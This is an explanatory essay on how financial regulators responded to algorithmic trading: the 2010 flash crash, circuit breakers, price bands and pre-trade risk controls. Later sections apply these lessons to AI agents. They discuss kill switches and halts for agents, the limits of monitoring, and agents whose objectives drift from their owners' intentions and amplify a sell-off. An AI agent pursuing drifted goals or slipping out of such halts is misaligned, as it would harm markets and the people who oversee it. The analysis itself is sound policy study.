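# How financial regulators absorbed algorithmic trading, and what carries over to AI agents

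## How trading became automated and what supervisors had in 2010

Algorithmic trading is trading in which software decides at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price, quantity or later handling. Professional trading without it is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority. ESMA coordinates the EU's national supervisors, the public bodies that check whether financial firms and markets follow the rules. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market collapsed and recovered within half an hour, and over the following years supervisors in the US and Europe built a set of rules for trading done by software. Those rules have since interested people who study AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. Whether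 a trading rule would work for agents depends on what it was for, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how an electronic market runs.

### An order book in miniature

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Here is one for an invented stock.

| Side | Price | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 |
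| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 500 |

The matching engine is the exchange's program that pairs incoming orders with those in the book, best price first and, at the same price, usually oldest first. If an investor sends an order to buy 300 shares at the best price available, she might get 200 shares at $10.02, which is all that is offered at that price, and the other 100 at $10.03. She pays $3,007, and the lowest selling price in the book is now a cent higher. An order for 1,000 shares would have used up all the sell orders in the book. Traders call the waiting orders liquidity, and most sudden price moves happen when a large order meets too little of it.

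A market maker is a trader who keeps both buy and sell orders waiting in the book and earns the gap between their prices, the spread. If the orders at $10.00 and $10.02 belong to a market maker, and it buys 200 shares at the lower price and sells them at the higher one, it earns $4. In 2010 many US exchanges also charged a fee, capped at 0.3 cents a share, to whoever traded against a waiting order, and used it to pay a rebate to whoever had placed that order. At a rebate of a quarter of a cent a share, the 400 shares bought and sold here earn the market maker another $1.

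The market maker's risk is a stale price. If the stock jumps to $10.10 on another exchange and the market maker has not yet cancelled its offer at $10.02, a faster trader buys those 200 shares and resells them. The market maker loses $16, the spread from four round trips. Speed is therefore profitable both for firms quoting prices and for firms trading against stale quotes, and they will pay for small advantages. The best known is co-location, in which the exchange rents out rack space in its data centre so that a customer's servers are close to the matching engine.

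By 2010, some exchanges were answering orders in under a millisecond, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The public feed that combined quotes from all venues took almost 6 milliseconds on average to process a quote in a Nasdaq stock. Co-located firms therefore had time to act on prices before anyone who relied on that feed saw them.

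High-frequency trading (HFT) is the part of algorithmic trading built around this race. It relies on very fast connections, many messages and short holding periods. A firm that makes markets this way may cancel 90% or more of its orders, often within a second of sending them, and tries to end the day with almost no open positions.

### From floor to screen to algorithm

Before computers, much trading took place in pits, where traders shouted and signalled to each other and wrote their deals on paper tickets. According to a commentary from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, the change took about three decades. Nasdaq began publishing prices electronically in the 1970s, London moved to electronic trading in the "Big Bang" of 1986, and electronic orders spread widely through the 1990s and early 2000s. In the commentary's plausible account, firms went along because once one group of traders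 used computers to read prices and place orders, holding out became expensive for everyone else. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, dates if/then rule systems for trading from about 1980, conventional machine learning from about 2000 and deep learning from about 2010. Those dates come from published research, and trading firms may have adopted each method later.

US regulators helped automate trading, mostly while trying to do something else. In 1998 the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, a lighter set of duties for "alternative trading systems", private electronic venues that match buyers and sellers without being full exchanges. More venues opened, and the same stock now had several prices at once, which fast arbitrage programs could exploit. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a 2014 briefing for the US Congress, also points to the SEC's order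 in 2000 that exchanges quote prices in decimals. Shares had traded in sixteenths of a dollar, so the change cut what a market maker earned from the smallest possible spread on 200 shares from $12.50 to $2. Market makers had to make up the difference with many more trades at a much lower cost each, which few humans could do.

The SEC adopted *Regulation NMS* in 2005. Its best-known part is the order protection rule, which stops a venue from executing a trade at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. An older version of the rule also protected floor brokers' quotes, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Trade-Through Rule* describes critics' complaints that this sheltered traditional exchanges from automatic matching. The new version protected only quotes that a trader could trade against immediately and electronically. Floor quotes were worth little once others could lawfully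 ignore them, and in October 2006 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began to offer fully automated access to its quotes.

The SEC's figures for NYSE-listed stocks give an idea of the speed of what followed:

| | 2005 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NYSE's share of volume in its own stocks | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to fill a small order on NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
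| Average trade size | 724 shares | 268 shares |

It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. The SEC itself called technology a primary driver, and Nasdaq stocks had traded electronically across many venues for more than a decade before 2010. For the NYSE, though, the timing points strongly to Regulation NMS. Hudson River Trading (2010), an HFT firm with an obvious interest in the matter, wrote to the SEC on 30 April 2010 that the agency's actions over fifteen years had opened up the US stock market.

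Europe made a similar change a little later. The first Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), which applied from November 2007, ended member states' power to force share trades onto the national exchange, and new electronic venues took business from the established exchanges.

By January 2010, estimates of HFT's share of US stock volume were typically half or more. The consultancy Rosenblatt Securities later put the share as high as two-thirds for 2008 to 2011, falling afterwards to about half. These estimates are uncertain because there was no agreed definition of HFT, and outsiders cannot easily tell from market data whether orders come from an HFT firm or from a broker splitting up a pension fund's large order.

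### Who watched which market

In the US, the SEC regulates stocks, stock options, and the brokers and exchanges that deal in them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and most other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share index. This split matters because a future on the S&P 500 index is economically almost the same as the 500 stocks in it, and arbitrage programs keep their prices closely aligned all day. Yet the SEC's 2010 review covered only stocks, though it invited comments on links with other markets.

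Below the two agencies is a layer of self-regulation. The exchanges write rules for their members, police them and file rule changes with the SEC. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under SEC oversight, is the front-line regulator of brokers. Coverage was uneven. In September 2009 exchanges handled about 64% of share volume. The rest went through alternative trading systems, which had no duty to police their own users, or through more than 200 brokers who filled customers' orders in-house. Not every firm that traded only its own money was a registered broker and FINRA member. In June 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, was still asking staff for a way to bring the unregistered firms into the system.

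In the EU, national authorities authorise and inspect firms. ESMA's job is to get them to do so in the same way, often through non-binding guidance such as its 2026 briefing. Neither ESMA nor the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) existed in May 2010. ESMA opened in January 2011, and the FCA took over the supervision of markets from the Financial Services Authority in 2013.

### The toolbox on 5 May 2010

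The most dramatic tool was the market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that stops all trading when prices fall too far. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost almost 22% in a day. By 2010 the triggers were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. No similar rule covered the collapse of a single stock across all the venues that traded it.

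Supervisors could also punish manipulation and front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order. Both were illegal whether a person or a program placed the order. But punishment came after the harm, and in 2010 the SEC publicly asked whether these laws were enough to deal with programs that rapidly place and cancel orders to trick other programs.

Disclosure rules were becoming outdated. Under the SEC's Rule 605, market centres published monthly statistics on how well they executed orders. The shortest time category for orders that waited in the book was zero to nine seconds. A market maker's program could place and cancel thousands of orders in that time.

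Specialists on the old NYSE floor were traders who had a privileged position in a given stock and in return accepted obligations about how they traded it. Supervisors had lost this tool by 2010, although nobody had abolished it. HFT firms had largely taken over the specialists' work, but nobody had imposed the obligations on them, so they could stop quoting whenever they liked.

Supervisors had very few rules for the trading software itself. The first MiFID had no regime for algorithmic trading. In the US, the SEC did not propose risk controls for brokers that give clients market access until January 2010, on the same day as its wider review. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, asked that month whether high-speed systems might "threaten the integrity of trading center operations and present systemic risk". Comments on the review were due by 21 April, fifteen days before the flash crash.

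### What separates a trading algorithm from an agent

The EU's MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, contains the definition that most later rules are based on. Trading counts as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to send the order at all, as well as its timing, price, quantity and management after submission. Systems that only route orders to a venue or process finished trades are excluded. The UK has kept the definition, and the FCA's glossary entry for *algorithmic trading* is nearly identical.

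ESMA reads this broadly. A trader who must click to approve every order is still trading algorithmically if a program chose the price. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not covered, as long as no algorithm handles the execution. Simple routers are not covered either, but "smart" routers that also adjust the order are. On this reading, an AI agent that decides how many shares to buy and sends the order is doing algorithmic trading, even if it also does other work.

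The typical trading algorithm has a fixed, narrow task. ESMA ties each strategy to a defined trading objective, such as making markets in certain instruments, and the UK text in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* refers to decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". A program that must sell 100,000 shares by four o'clock can choose when and how fast to sell, and little more. By contrast, an AI agent told to reduce a company's exposure to the dollar has to work out what the task involves. It might read contracts, write to a bank or renegotiate with a supplier, and it might never place a trade.

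The algorithm's output is also numeric. An order is a price, a quantity and a few codes, so a machine can compare it with a limit in microseconds and reject it if it breaches the limit. An agent produces emails, code and payments along with any orders, and there is no obvious numerical limit to check an email against.

A trading algorithm acts in one market or a few linked ones, where an operator sees every order and can refuse or cancel it, but no single operator sees everything an AI agent does across a mailbox, a bank account and other companies' websites.

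These contrasts have exceptions. ESMA's list of algorithmic activities includes programs that choose among asset classes and venues. Trading systems that use reinforcement learning find their strategies by trial and error instead of following rules written by a person. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain treats agency as a matter of degree, comparing it to a set of dials that run from 0 to 11. On these dials, a market-making program is near the top for speed and low for most of the others.

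### Who first made the comparison

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who builds trading agents, told AI researchers in a 2016 talk, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, that he looked at finance because it was critical to the economy, potentially fragile, and already made wide use of AI. In a profile by the Future of Life Institute, he argued that trading agents are hard to control because they react so fast and anybody can copy them. He and the finance scholar Uday Rajan developed these ideas in a 2017 essay, *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, part of a special issue on ethics and AI (Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, *Editor's Introduction*). The essay studies trading agents for their own sake and as a case study for regulating autonomous agents in general. Wellman and Rajan expected more competent agents to take the initiative at wider levels, which would require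 clearer legal boundaries and a better capacity to enforce them.

Zittrain's 2024 article in *The Atlantic* is about AI agents in general. It opens with the 2010 crash as an early example of programs acting on the world faster than their owners could follow.

In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Alessio Azzutti, a lecturer in law and technology at Glasgow, uses a timeline to argue that financial regulation has always trailed trading technology and that the gap is widest now, about a decade after the MiFID II reforms. He concedes that the timeline is somewhat simplistic. His stronger criticism of the trading rules comes from comparing MiFID II with the EU's AI Act of 2024. He finds that the Act's duties for makers of "high-risk" systems are more detailed than MiFID II's duties for firms that run trading algorithms, including on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The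 Act's duties don't currently apply to AI-based trading, which is not on its high-risk list, and he thinks regulators should rank trading systems by risk in a similar way. However, he is comparing legal texts, and a longer list of duties need not make a market safer. Supervisors have been enforcing the MiFID II duties since 2018 and have seen where firms fall short.

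## Halting the market after a price collapse

The crash of 6 May 2010 started in the futures market for the E-mini, a contract on the S&P 500 worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 at the time. The E-mini trades only on Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). SEC and CFTC staff spent almost five months reconstructing the afternoon. Their joint report of September 2010 remains the standard account, though researchers have since disputed parts of it.

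### The afternoon of 6 May

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May, when the market was already volatile and short of buyers, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no price limit and no minimum time. The sale took about twenty minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had made another sale of at least this size using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

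A volume target is a common way to sell a large position, because a busy market can usually absorb more. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program with a 9% target sells 4,500 in the next, and if 100,000 trade, it sells 9,000. But volume can rise without any new buyers. HFT firms bought many of the first contracts, then began selling them at about 2:41 to return to their usual small positions. They sold largely to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling algorithm counted all these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

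Arbitrage traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders for E-minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At that moment the CME's matching engine stopped trading for five seconds. The pause was triggered by Stop Logic, a function that guards against cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One trader's stop-loss sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another sale. When such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent, the engine enters a "reserve state" in which traders can send, change and cancel orders but no trades take place. It then reopens with the same kind of auction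 that starts the trading day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Stocks had no joint pause and kept falling. Schapiro (2010), testifying to the Senate two weeks later, put the Dow's low at 2:47 p.m., 9.16% below the previous day's close. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall, and under the rules of the time even that would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

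Some stocks fell far more than the index. Many market makers had switched off their programs, and in places the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that market makers posted to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $0.01. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled those trades, but an investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price had to bear the loss. By 3:08 most prices were back near their old levels.

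The NYSE could slow trading in a single stock. According to an analysis by CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, the NYSE slowed Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10. Both stocks reached their lowest price more than a minute later, as orders went to other venues that had not paused. CME Group had an interest in showing that the trouble lay in the stock market, and another of its examples, 3M, does not fit, since 3M hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed it. But Accenture's one-cent trades, which came after the NYSE slowed the stock, are strong evidence that a pause on one venue did little good while the others stayed open.

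### The dispute over the cause

Much of the public argument was about whether HFT firms had caused the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined this with unusually good data, obtained through the CFTC. The data covered every E-mini trade in the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May 2010, with the account on each side, and included more than 15,000 accounts. The paper classed accounts as middlemen based on their trading over the three days before the crash. A middleman had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of those days, end the day with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stay close to that position from minute to minute. The paper labelled the 16 busiest middlemen High Frequency Traders and the rest, of which about 190 were active on a typical day, Market Makers. The 16 High Frequency Traders made up 34% of volume before the crash.

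Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The relationship for the High Frequency Traders was statistically the same during the collapse as on the three ordinary days, but it changed for the Market Makers. Neither group took on much risk, as the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. During the fall, traders building short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than traders building long positions bought. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders absorbed most of the difference.

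This result does not fully clear the HFT firms, though some people read it that way, because the researchers also found that these firms were good at trading just ahead of price changes. On ordinary days they accounted for 34% of the buying that took sellers' waiting orders at the best price, but for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that price went up. This is consistent with picking off stale quotes. The firms did much the same on 6 May, and shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further. The researchers don't claim to show causation, since prices and holdings affect each other, and they could see trades but not the orders that never traded. A supervisor looking for HFT programs that had departed from their normal behaviour would have found little. That is a good argument for halts, which work without anyone identifying a culprit.

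Nanex, a market data firm, questioned the role of the mutual fund company. It argued that the company's algorithm only waited for buyers to come to it and did most of its selling after the market had hit bottom, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). The joint report's figures support the point about timing, since the algorithm had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause. But the claim that it only waited for buyers looks wrong. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance scholars who obtained the seller's trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available.

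Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, think that arbitrage between markets broke down, so that the seller could reach only the buyers in its own market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices for the same stocks drifted apart across venues before the big fall, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the worst point, E-minis were on offer at more than 1% below what buyers were bidding for SPY. They estimate that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading through this gap, so the seller, a suspected cause of the crash, was also harmed by it. They call their evidence suggestive.

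David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found warning signs hours before the 2010 crash in a measure of how likely market makers were to be trading against better-informed traders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analyzed detailed market data and reached conclusions close to those of the joint report. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed market conditions and a large sell order executed in a disruptive way, and thought it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US authorities later charged with spoofing, could have caused the crash.

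Nearly all of these accounts describe a large sale in a market with too few buyers, but they differ on why the buyers were missing.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Within two weeks, before the cause had been established, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any stock whose price moved beyond a set limit. In its reply to the joint report, CME Group (2010) asked for uniform price limits across all stock and stock-derivative markets, and for brief pauses like its own.

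The first version, from June 2010, stopped trading in a stock on all US venues for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It initially covered S&P 500 stocks. Because it reacted to trades that had already happened, a mistaken trade could trigger a halt. The first halt was in Washington Post Company stock, after erroneous trades at about twice the proper price.

Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced these breakers from April 2013, blocks bad trades before they happen. For each stock, the system sets a band around a reference price, which is roughly the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side for large companies and many funds, and 10% or more for most others. With a reference price of $100 and a 5% band, no venue may execute a trade below $95 or above $105. If a large seller uses up all the buy orders down to $95, the seller's remaining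 shares can wait on offer at $95 but cannot trade lower. If buyers take them within 15 seconds, trading continues as normal. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading on every venue for five minutes, then reopens the stock with an auction.

The bands move with the reference price. If the stock trades at around $96 for five minutes, the new limits are $91.20 and $100.80. A stock can therefore lose half its value in a day without a pause, as long as it falls slowly enough. The system allows this deliberately, because bad news about a company should lower its share price. The bands are meant to stop sudden falls caused by a shortage of buyers, and they would prevent a drop like Accenture's to one cent.

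Regulators revised the market-wide circuit breaker at the same time:

| | In May 2010 | Since April 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index | Dow Jones | S&P 500 |
| Falls that trigger a halt | 10%, 20%, 30% | 7%, 13%, 20% |
| Halt after the smallest trigger | One hour before 2:00 p.m., 30 minutes until 2:30, none later | 15 minutes before 3:25 p.m., none later |

The percentages are measured from the previous day's close. On 12 March 2020, for instance, People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed trigger levels of 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10, which are 7%, 13% and 20% below the S&P 500's previous close of 2,741.38. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 fell by as much as about 8.6% on 6 May 2010, so the new thresholds would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes.

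European law took a looser approach, with no EU-wide threshold like the American 7%. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), an ESMA working paper, cites the 2010 crash among the events that showed why venues need to keep trading orderly when prices move suddenly. Article 48 of MiFID II requires each trading venue to be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move significantly over a short period, either on that venue or on a related one. In exceptional cases the venue must also be able to cancel trades. Each venue sets its own thresholds, based partly on how easily the instrument trades, and reports them to its national supervisor. A halt on one European exchange does not automatically stop the others, but a venue that matters for the instrument's liquidity must notify its supervisor when it halts trading, so that the authorities can consider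 a wider halt. In May 2022, four years after these duties took effect, a mistaken order from one bank still briefly pushed down share prices in several countries.

### When halts got in the way

On Monday 24 August 2015, worries about the Chinese economy sent US shares lower at the open. The S&P 500 was down about 5% within minutes, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Trading in individual securities was paused 1,278 times that day. The pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, which covered the SEC's preliminary study.

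Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Arbitrage keeps the fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the basket is worth $50 per fund share and the fund trades at $45, an arbitrageur can buy the fund, sell the basket and make about $5, and the buying pushes the fund's price back up. On 24 August arbitrageurs could not do this. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the NYSE's own safeguards for a disorderly opening kept nearly half of the securities that the funds held from starting to trade on time. Nobody could be sure what the baskets were worth, or sell them. Fund prices plunged and hit their own bands, and each pause then stopped arbitrageurs from buying the funds as well.

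So although each safeguard did its job, together they made pricing worse. The halts don't explain everything, however. The price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though its stocks are listed on Nasdaq and weren't held up by the NYSE's late openings. The National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016), which summarizes the SEC staff's findings, also mentions the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. The exchanges later changed the plan so that no venue may restart trading in a paused stock before its listing exchange has reopened it.

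### Four halts in ten days

The market-wide circuit breaker had its first real test in the pandemic. It had halted trading on only one earlier day, 27 October 1997, as Benjamin Connault of the exchange IEX notes in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% and all US stock trading stopped for 15 minutes. On 16 March the halt came about a second after the opening bell. The index did not reach the 13% trigger on any of the four days. That September the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the episode, which led to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The thresholds became permanent in 2022, unchanged.

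Economists have long worried that a circuit breaker might cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, and if enough traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold. Researchers call this the magnet effect. The most striking case came in January 2016, when China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the breaker's first day, the market hit the 5% threshold, reopened, and reached 7% about six minutes later. Three days later, it reached 7% only about two minutes after reopening. The authorities suspended the breaker after four trading days.

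The American evidence from 2020 suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, studied trades and quotes around the four halts. Its researchers found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt rather than rush to sell. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased on average and prices became more informative. The exchanges run the halts, so they have a stake in the findings. The evidence is also limited because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to build up.

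Nobody can observe the same trading day both with and without a circuit breaker, so Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and his co-authors compared the two cases in a mathematical model. According to MIT Sloan, a breaker in their model generally lowers prices and makes them more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. This happens because investors who have borrowed to buy shares dislike being unable to sell during a halt. They cut their positions as the threshold gets close, and more cautious investors will buy from them only at a lower price. The result depends on how much the investors in the model borrow and disagree.

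The different outcomes in China and the US may be due to the design of their circuit breakers. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders could see that the market was about to shut for the day. The first two US thresholds are six points apart. The magnet effect probably exists, but the 2020 halts suggest it is weak when the next threshold is far away and the first halt lasts only 15 minutes.

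### Herding among AI traders

Price bands apply to orders regardless of who sends them, so they already cover an AI agent that trades shares on an exchange. Supervisors are asking whether that will be enough. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Bank's testing will focus on herding, where many traders act the same way at the same time, which can deepen a price fall.

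Breeden (2026) gave the speech *Agents of change* at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. She thinks trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She worries that AI agents might respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers and amplify a sell-off, particularly if their objectives had drifted from the ones their owners intended. She asked whether markets need a new guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could slow or halt all trading if malfunctioning models made prices collapse. She also asked whether designers could write public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

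It isn't obvious what such a guardrail would add to the 7% rule, which already halts trading for everyone. It could halt only AI traders and let people and simpler programs carry on, but exchanges would then have to know which orders come from AI agents. Such a halt might also remove many buyers just when they are needed, as happened in 2010 when market makers switched off their programs.

Herding raises a harder problem for halts, which help when they give other buyers time to arrive. In May 2010, the High Frequency Traders were alike in how little risk they would hold, but after a five-second pause other kinds of trader bought the E-mini because it looked cheap. If most fund managers come to rely on the same two or three language models, those models might reassess the news during a 15-minute halt and reach the same conclusion as before. If arbitrageurs and long-term investors also thought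 alike, the market would lose the protection that different kinds of trader provided in 2010.

Experiments can test whether language models really do reach similar conclusions about investments. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, a body that serves central banks, is working on such a test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers are building a simulated financial market with two kinds of portfolio manager, one that follows fixed rules and one that is an agent running on a large language model. They will compare how the two interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time under controlled conditions. According to the project's poster, they also want to identify what drives correlated behaviour, see whether it gets worse under stress, and try out interventions.

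BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had not published results. The design is sensible because the rule-following managers provide a baseline. Rule-followers can herd too, such as when they all sell after the same loss, and the comparison should show whether language models herd more. But the simulated agents decide how to divide a portfolio, so the results will bear more directly on a sell-off that lasts for days than on a crash that lasts for minutes. A finding about one generation of models also may not hold for the next.

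### Halting agents that act outside markets

The five-second pause in Chicago worked because every E-mini trade passes through one matching engine, so stopping that engine stopped all E-mini trading. US stocks trade on many venues, so to get the same effect, regulators had to bind all of them to one plan and give the listing exchange the power to call a pause.

An AI agent that runs errands for a company has no such central point. If its bank refuses a payment, it can still send emails, change files or place an order through another website. Payments are the closest match to a market, since a handful of networks process most of them and every payment has an amount. Breeden notes that technology firms and payment systems are working to let agents complete purchases themselves, but warns that they may each develop separate protocols, which would recreate the patchwork of 2010.

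A halt might work better if the companies that provide AI models imposed it. An agent that runs on a provider's servers stops when the provider stops answering it, and one provider may serve a very large number of agents. This would not reach agents running on open models, which people can download and run on their own machines. In her remarks on cyber risk, Breeden says open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. A halt by the large providers would therefore miss some quite capable agents, and people who wanted to avoid halts would have a reason to use open models.

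A halt also needs a signal that everyone accepts. Any trader can check whether the S&P 500 is 7% below the previous close, and nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified. Even in markets the signal is imperfect. On 24 August 2015 many funds were mispriced, and the price bands took their reference points from those prices. Yueshen suggests also watching the gaps between prices on different venues, which he thinks might give three to ten minutes' warning of a crash.

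There is no obvious equivalent number for agents that write emails and software. A supervisor could count payments per minute, new accounts or failed logins, and stop an agent when the count was far above its recent average, much as the price bands do. That would catch an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that sends a single disastrous email or fills a report with invented figures, because someone has to look at the work to know that anything is wrong. Thresholds low enough to catch quieter failures would also halt many agents that were only busy.

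Stopping also has to be safe. When a stock pauses, its owners still own it, traders can cancel their waiting orders, and the main harm is delay. Even a delay can be serious, as the fund arbitrageurs found in 2015. An agent, however, may stop halfway through a task that is worse half-done than not started. For example, a halt might catch an agent after it has installed a security update on 2,000 of a company's 5,000 computers. Breeden points out that attackers can work backwards from a published update to the flaw it repairs, so the other 3,000 would be at more risk than before the update's release. For a task like this, the safe response to an alarm might be to let the agent finish, or to have a person ready to take over.

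Restarting a market is also easier than restarting AI agents. The reopening auction collects everyone's new orders and sets a single opening price. An agent restarted after an hour still has a plan based on conditions before the halt, so it needs to check what has changed, including what other halted agents left unfinished. Some of what agents do, such as sending an email that a customer has already read, also can't be reversed the way exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades after the crash.

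## Limits checked before an order is sent

A pre-trade control checks an order before it leaves the firm, whereas a circuit breaker acts only after prices have moved. The firm's computers compare the order with preset limits and reject it if it breaks one. If a trader types three zeros too many, the controls should stop the order from reaching the market. The US has required these controls since 2011 and the EU since 2018, but firms have still made some very expensive mistakes.

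### The Market Access Rule

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there has to go through a broker. Passing orders through a broker's systems takes time, and by 2010 some brokers let their fastest customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code. With "naked" access, the broker did not check orders first. The broker was legally responsible for the trading but might learn about it only afterwards, and some brokers took the customer's word that it had its own controls.

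The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that ended naked access, gives an example of what could go wrong. Some programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If one of them malfunctioned and repeatedly sent orders for 300 shares at $20, each worth only $6,000, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total.

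The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to every broker that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, and to the operator of any alternative trading system that gives non-brokers access. A hedge fund that trades through a broker has no duties under the rule. Some brokers argued that the rule should cover only naked access, where a customer's orders reach the market without passing through the broker's checks, because that was where the danger lay. The SEC also covered brokers trading their own money, because a broker's software can malfunction just as a customer's can.

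Brokers must run two kinds of financial check, one of which is on credit. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must reject any order that would take the running total over either limit. The total counts all orders sent, whether or not they have traded. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit sends 500 orders of $6,000 each in half a second. The broker's systems will block every order after the 166th. If they counted only completed trades, the total might still be near zero while $3 million of orders sat in the market.

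Market makers disliked this because most of their orders never trade. The SEC therefore lets brokers apply a discount. If a broker's model predicts that 5% of a customer's waiting orders will trade, the broker can count $10 million of them as $500,000, as long as it keeps checking the model against actual trades. The discount is sensible on a normal day, but it is likely to fail when prices fall fast, because a market maker's waiting buy orders can then all trade at once.

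A broker can also divide a customer's credit limit among exchanges instead of keeping one running total. If a customer has a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges, the broker can give it $200,000 at each. Some credit can go unused because the customer can't move it between exchanges, but the customer can't exceed $1 million in total, even if the five systems never communicate.

The other financial check is for mistakes. The broker's systems must reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. One of the SEC's examples is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value would miss the mistake, but comparing the order's price with the current share price would catch it. The SEC wants these checks to work order by order or "over a short period of time", because a series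 of orders can be a mistake even if each one looks fine.

The broker must also block orders in stocks that an exchange has halted and in securities that the customer may not trade. It must let only authorised people use the trading systems.

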